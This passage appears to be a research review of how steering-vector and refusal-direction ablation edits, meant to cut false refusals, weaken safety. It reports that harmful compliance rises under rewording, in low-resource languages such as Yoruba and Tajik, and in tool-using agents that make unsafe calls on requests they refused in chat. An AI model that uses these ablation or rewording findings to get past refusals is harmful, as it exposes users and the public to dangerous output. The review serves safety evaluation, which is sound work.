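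| Heavily reworded | 1.5 | 95% | 98% |

On 100 plain requests, the edit would add about one harmful answer, which could easily be chance. On 100 moderately reworded requests, it would add 12. Heavy rewording reveals little about the edit's effect, because the unedited model already answers almost everything. The most useful rewordings are therefore ones the unedited model sometimes refuses.

Even with full orthogonalization (λ = 1), ablation can remove refusals of some harmful requests. Suppose the model refuses when the horizontal coordinate plus half the vertical one exceeds 3.2. Ablation sets the vertical coordinate to zero. A plain harmful request at (4, 0) scores 4 before and after, so the model still refuses it. A pseudo-harmful request at (3, 2) drops from 4 to 3, so the model now answers it, as intended. But a reworded harmful request at (2.8, 1) drops from 3.3 to 2.8, so the model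 answers that too.

A test on plain requests would find no change in this case. The example is artificial, but reworded harmful requests do resemble pseudo-harmful ones, because the wording of both is misleading about how harmful they are. Reworded harmful requests look safer than they are and pseudo-harmful requests look more harmful, so an edit aimed at one kind may well affect the other.

### A direct test of false-refusal ablation

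The plain-request results from *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* gave some support to the claim that ablation preserves safety. The same study also tested 100 harmful requests, each reworded in 25 fixed ways, and those results are evidence against the claim. The table shows the share of responses to harmful requests that the classifier Llama Guard 2 labeled safe, and the share of OR-Bench-Hard's pseudo-harmful requests that the models answered.

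| Model | Safe on plain requests | Safe on reworded requests | Pseudo-harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% → 94% | 55% → 30% | 43% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88% → 93% | 60% → 48% | 52% → 87% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95% → 96% | 92% → 83% | 64% → 92% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 92% → 96% | 60% → 50% | 35% → 55% |

When harmful requests were reworded, the rate of harmful answers rose by 9 to 25 percentage points, far more than a developer is likely to accept. The model that improved most on pseudo-harmful requests also had the largest rise in harmful answers to reworded requests. In Qwen2.5-7B, the activations for reworded harmful requests were much closer to those for harmless requests than the activations for the plain versions were, as the threshold account predicts.

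The 2,500 reworded prompts are 25 versions each of only 100 requests, so they provide less information than 2,500 unrelated prompts would. If the 25 versions of a request gave no more information than one, the 95% interval for Llama-3.1-8B would run from a loss of 38 points to a loss of 12, and the intervals for the other three models would reach zero. That is the most pessimistic assumption, though, and safety fell in all four models.

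The study also departed from the original method by using partial orthogonalization, which suggests a λ below 1 and so less protection than in the original main results. It intervened at a chosen layer and token position, while the original edit acts at every layer. The harmful requests used to build the vectors and those used for testing both came from JailbreakBench, which probably improved the results on plain requests. None of this explains the contrast between plain and reworded requests, since both sets of results come from the same edited models.

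Four other steering methods showed the same pattern in this study. Adding harmful requests paired with refusals to their training examples did not prevent the losses when requests were reworded. A developer therefore can't assume that an edit is robust because it was designed with harmful requests in mind.

A test plan should therefore give both versions of the model the same reworded harmful requests and set a separate margin for them. It should also include safe requests reworded in the same way, which would show whether the edited model can still tell the two apart.

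### Vectors built for harmless purposes

Other researchers have found that steering can weaken safety even when the steering is unrelated to harmful requests. Their studies add vectors to a model's activations instead of ablating a false-refusal vector, so they provide only indirect evidence about ablation, but they help explain how an edit meant for one purpose can affect refusals.

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied two edits that a developer might plausibly make. One vector made models more compliant and was built from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with a refusing and a complying opening. The other made models write in JSON, a structured data format, and was built from 400 formatting prompts. Both worked as intended on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. For example, Gemma's refusals of ordinary harmless requests fell from 18% to 1%, and its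 valid JSON outputs rose from 69% to 81%.

On plain requests, both vectors raised harmful compliance in all three models. Across HarmBench's 400 requests, the compliance vector raised it from 2% to 38.5% in Llama-3-8B. The JSON vector, whose training data was unrelated to safety, raised it from 0% to 11.5% in Llama-2-7B.

On **reworded requests**, an adaptive test succeeded 77% of the time against the unsteered Llama-2-7B, 95% with the compliance vector and 89% with the JSON vector. The success rate could have risen by at most 23 points, so the compliance vector's 18-point rise isn't directly comparable to the 36-point rise on plain requests in Llama-3-8B. The compliance vector also raised the success rates of two other adaptive tests on Llama-2-7B, from 10% to 20% and from 20% to 34%. Those tests used 50 requests each, so the exact sizes of the rises are uncertain.

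The compliance vector damaged refusals of plain harmful requests so much that an ordinary test would have caught it. The damage is therefore a poor example of a hidden weakness, but it shows that a vector built only from harmless data can severely weaken refusals of harmful requests.

Xiong and colleagues also compared the steered and unsteered models' word predictions along 125 harmful answers. The vectors changed predictions most for the first few tokens, which usually determine whether a model refuses or complies. Someone testing false-refusal ablation could make the same comparison on harmful requests, including reworded ones that the model barely refuses. A large shift would be a warning sign even if the model still refused.

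They explain the effect with a threshold. If u is the direction that decides refusal, a request with activation x has a score u·x, and the model refuses when the score is high enough. Adding a vector v at strength α gives

new score = u·x + α(u·v)

so every request's score changes by the same amount. Ablation along a direction w of length one works differently:

new score = u·x − (u·w)(w·x)

The change from ablation depends on the request's component along w. Orthogonalization aims to make u·w zero, using the refusal vector as an estimate of u. If that estimate is slightly wrong, ablation mainly weakens refusals of requests that have a large component along w because they resemble pseudo-harmful ones, while refusals of plainly harmful requests may hardly change.

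Xiong and colleagues' evidence from the models' activations is weaker. They plotted the activations in two dimensions using t-SNE and found that steering moved about 60% of harmful requests to the harmless side of a line. Because t-SNE distorts distances, that percentage doesn't measure how many refusals would fail.

### Safety loss that follows the overlap with refusal

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested whether a steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction predicts the damage it does to safety. They used vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They added each vector at several positive and negative strengths and gave the models JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests, both plain and in two fixed rewordings.

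Steering typically changed the share of plain requests that got harmful answers by less than 15 points. On reworded requests, the change often exceeded 30 points and ranged from a fall of 50 to a rise of 57. The table shows the average size of the change, regardless of direction, over all vectors and strengths. The reworded column is the mean of the two rewordings.

| Model | Average change, plain | Average change, reworded | Reduction after removing the overlap |
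|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.7 points | 2.4 points | 11% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.5 points | 3.9 points | 25% |
| Gemma-7B | 4.2 points | 5.0 points | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.9 points | 10.8 points | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.3 points | 18.1 points | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.2 points | 15.3 points | 19% |

The 7B, 14B and 32B Qwen models have similar results on plain requests but behave differently when the requests are reworded. A developer who tested only plain requests might conclude that the 32B model was the least affected of the four Qwen models.

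For one of the rewordings, Li and colleagues compared each vector's effect with its cosine similarity to the refusal direction. Vectors made the model safer if they pointed towards refusal and less safe if they pointed away from it. The correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five models, but there was no clear relationship in Qwen2.5-3B.

Lowering the cosine by 0.1 increased the rise in harmful compliance per unit of steering strength by about 4 points in Llama-2-7B and about 19 points in Qwen2.5-32B. This sensitivity grew with model size within the Qwen family, but it differed more than threefold among the three 7B models, so size isn't the only cause. A small overlap that is harmless in one model could therefore increase harmful compliance in another.

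Vectors that opposed refusal also tended to lower false refusals. In the Qwen models, steering towards self-awareness reduced refusals of benign requests, while steering with a vector aligned with refusal sharply increased them. The vector that weakened safety would therefore have scored better on a test that measured only false refusals.

The last column is the most relevant to false-refusal ablation. Before adding each vector, Li and colleagues subtracted its component along the refusal direction, the same operation as full orthogonalization. This reduced the average disturbance by only 11 to 25%, whereas in the original ablation experiment, orthogonalization removed nearly all the damage to plain refusals in Llama-2-7B. The vectors and interventions differ, so the results don't conflict, but the audit shows that a vector orthogonal to one refusal direction can still keep most of its effect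 on safety.

Li and colleagues suggest two reasons, both familiar from studies of model internals. Refusal may depend on several directions, and directions at right angles in one layer may not stay at right angles in later layers.

### Finding the part that does the damage

Two of the same researchers later tried to find a better direction to remove. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, published in August, let an optimization procedure search for it. If v is the steering vector and d is a direction of length one, the repaired vector is

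v* = v − d(d·v)

The procedure adjusts the steering vector d so that the steered model keeps the unsteered model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. The adjusted vector must still produce nearly the same steering effect and must not make refusals of benign requests more likely.

Li and Kasneci tested vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness in three models. They used plain requests and six kinds of rewording, three of which were not used in the search. At standard strength, the original vectors raised harmful compliance on plain requests by 0.6 points in Qwen2.5-7B and 1.4 points in Qwen2.5-14B, but the average increases across the six kinds of rewording were 12 and 21 points. In Llama-3.1-8B, the increases were 8 points on plain requests and 11 on reworded ones.

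The Qwen results clearly show a thinner margin. If a rise of up to two points were allowed, both measured rises on plain requests would look acceptable.

The next table gives average harmful compliance over all seven conditions.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
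| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Removing the ordinary refusal direction reversed 13 to 45% of the average rise in harmful compliance. In Llama-3.1-8B, it had no effect on the worst combination of vector and rewording, where harmful compliance stayed at about 51%. Removing the learned direction brought the averages close to or below those of the unsteered models, and the reduction also held for the unseen rewordings.

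The steering effect was about 88% of its original size in Qwen2.5-14B and larger than the original in the other two models, so the damaging part of these vectors was largely separable from the useful part. The paper comes from the same group as the audit, so their agreement about the refusal direction is not independent confirmation.

A safety repair can easily bring false refusals back, as an experiment with the constraints shows. For the corrigibility vector in Llama-3.1-8B, the full method left harmful compliance 1.6 points above the unsteered level and false refusals 1.8 points below it. Without the constraint on false refusals, harmful compliance fell to 0.2 points above the unsteered level, but false refusals rose by 13.2 points. Without either constraint, false refusals rose by 50.4 points.

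A similar search might improve on orthogonalization for false-refusal ablation, but the task would be harder. Making a model more corrigible doesn't require it to refuse less, so the search can discard any part of the vector that weakens refusal. But a false-refusal vector is meant to reduce refusals, and the part that makes the model answer pseudo-harmful requests may overlap with the part that makes it answer reworded harmful ones. Success with corrigibility doesn't show that these two parts can be separated.

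Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026) took a related approach in *OPIUM*, in July. Their method searches for a new steering vector of the same length as the original. The new vector should produce the same later-layer activations as the original vector on prompts where steering is useful, and the same activations as the unsteered model on harmful prompts. The search needs only 32 prompts of each kind.

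In Qwen2.5-7B, a corrigibility vector raised harmful compliance from 28.7% to 45.0% on 320 plain HarmBench requests. Removing the refusal direction didn't fully restore safety. OPIUM lowered the rate to between 26.6% and 34.1%, depending on which layer's activations the researchers compared. They have no principled rule for choosing that layer, so the 26.6% figure is probably optimistic.

Aravindan and colleagues also applied the method to false refusals, starting from a vector that makes models refuse more. They didn't include directional ablation in this part of the comparison.

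| Model | Benign requests fully answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, unedited | 56.3% | 32.5% |
| With the refusal vector | 38.4% | 14.1% |
| With OPIUM | 61.3% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unedited | 43.7% | 25.3% |
| With the refusal vector | 39.0% | 15.3% |
| With OPIUM | 41.0% | 20.3% |

OPIUM improved on the unedited Qwen model by five points in both columns. With about 320 requests per column, chance could account for either change. The unedited Qwen model's harmful compliance also differed by 3.8 points between the paper's two experiments, nearly as much as the improvement. OPIUM made Llama safer but slightly less helpful than the unedited model.

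OPIUM's tests used only plain harmful requests. Given the Qwen results in Li and Kasneci's tests, good results on plain requests can't establish that the repair holds when requests are reworded. Anyone who repairs a false-refusal vector in either of these ways should repeat all the tests with kinds of rewording not used in the repair.

### Other languages

An edit built from English requests also changes how a model responds in other languages. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang and colleagues translated 572 harmful test requests from English into 13 languages. When they ablated a refusal vector built from English, compliance with the harmful requests rose substantially in every language. Vectors built from German, Chinese or Thai had much the same effect, because the refusal directions in different languages were roughly parallel.

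If refusal directions in different languages are nearly parallel, orthogonalizing the false-refusal vector against the English one should also protect much of refusal in other languages. But the study ablated general refusal vectors, not false-refusal vectors, and because the directions are only roughly parallel, a vector orthogonal to the English one could still overlap somewhat with the others.

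In many languages, models also refuse harmful requests less reliably than in English, even before any edit. Unedited Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.9% of the harmful requests in English, 25.0% in Japanese, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. The activations of harmful and harmless requests were often less clearly separated outside English. If an edit moved every request a fifth of a standard deviation towards being answered, again assuming a bell curve, harmful compliance would rise from 1.9% to about 3.0% in English, but from 29% to about 36% in Korean. A test only in English could therefore miss a much larger increase in Korean.

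*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, October 2026) found limits to the claim that the refusal direction is universal across languages. It tested Qwen2.5-14B in three languages with relatively little training data. Before ablation, the model answered 24.7% of the harmful requests in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Ablating the English refusal vector raised the Belarusian figure to 99%. Vectors built from Bashkir and Tajik transferred poorly to English, where the model complied with only 6% and 33% of harmful requests, respectively, after they were ablated.

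When a model already answers most harmful requests, a raw percentage can't rise much. Ivanova therefore measured the share of remaining refusals that an edit removed:

(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise in compliance from 90% to 95% removes half of the remaining refusals, while a rise from 2% to 7% removes about 5% of them. This measure becomes unstable when few refusals remain, so the raw rates should appear beside it. Her results come from one model and from machine translations that she checked by hand. She is fluent in Russian and has a background in Turkish and Farsi.

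A test plan for an edited model should cover the languages its users write in, and should include some in which the unedited model refuses most harmful requests but not nearly all. Korean would be a good choice for Llama-3.1-8B. Testing in Yoruba would show little about the edit, because the unedited model already refuses few harmful requests in that language, though a developer should still know about that weakness. The plan should also include translated pseudo-harmful requests. Many false refusals depend on a word with two meanings, such as "kill", and a literal translation may lose the harmless meaning.

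### Agents that use tools

An agent is a model that can act through tools, such as by sending a payment or changing a record. It can do harm without writing a harmful sentence, so a judge that reads only its text can miss the harm. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested this in October with 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. They wrote each intent as three prompts, which were an ordinary chat request, a request to a model with tools, and a request to a model with tools under added pressure.

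Twenty fixed rules determine how the tool calls are scored. A rule might flag a call that asks for protected patient data or leaves out a required authorisation. The wording of the model's reply doesn't affect the score.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those that led to an unsafe tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% |
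| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% |

The last column covers the tool setting without added pressure. Qwen and Llama refused almost the same share of harmful requests in chat, but when given tools, Qwen was more than twice as likely as Llama to act on requests it had refused in chat. Instructions that stressed safety reduced unsafe calls in every model but didn't eliminate them. Because the tool prompts also included explicit requests to use tools, the study can't separate the effect of having tools from that of the different wording.

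Gupta and colleagues also ablated a general refusal direction. In chat, this lowered refusals of harmful requests in three models, with the largest drop in Command-R, from 68% to 33%. When the models had tools, the same edit raised the rate of tool calls in some models and lowered it in others, by roughly 5 to 22 percentage points. After the edit, 64 to 78% of the calls were unsafe, compared with 61 to 89% before. The edit's effect on refusals in chat therefore poorly predicted its effect on actions.

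Some of these results may reflect poorly chosen directions. Ablation raised chat refusals in Qwen and Gemma, the opposite of what removing a refusal direction should do. Only Command-R's direction passed the usual check that ablation leaves responses to harmless prompts nearly unchanged. The experiment did not include a false-refusal vector, so it shows why agents need their own test but not how ablating such a vector would affect their refusals of harmful requests.

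The test should run the original and edited models on the same harmful and benign tasks, and report how often each model calls a tool and how often those calls are unsafe. Command-R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but all of those calls were unsafe. If removing false refusals doubled how often it called a tool on these requests, and all the calls were still unsafe, the share of harmful requests that led to unsafe calls would rise from 11% to 22%, even if its chat refusals didn't change. The benign tasks would show whether the edit had also made the agent more useful.

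Scoring actions with fixed rules avoids arguments about whether a reply counts as a refusal, but it also produces errors. The rules flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of benign runs with tools, which is about as large as a strict margin for harmful compliance, so someone should read the calls whose label changed after the edit. The benchmark also records only one proposed call and does not execute it. A developer whose agent works through many steps would need to run whole tasks in a sandbox, because a series of calls that each look acceptable can still cause harm.
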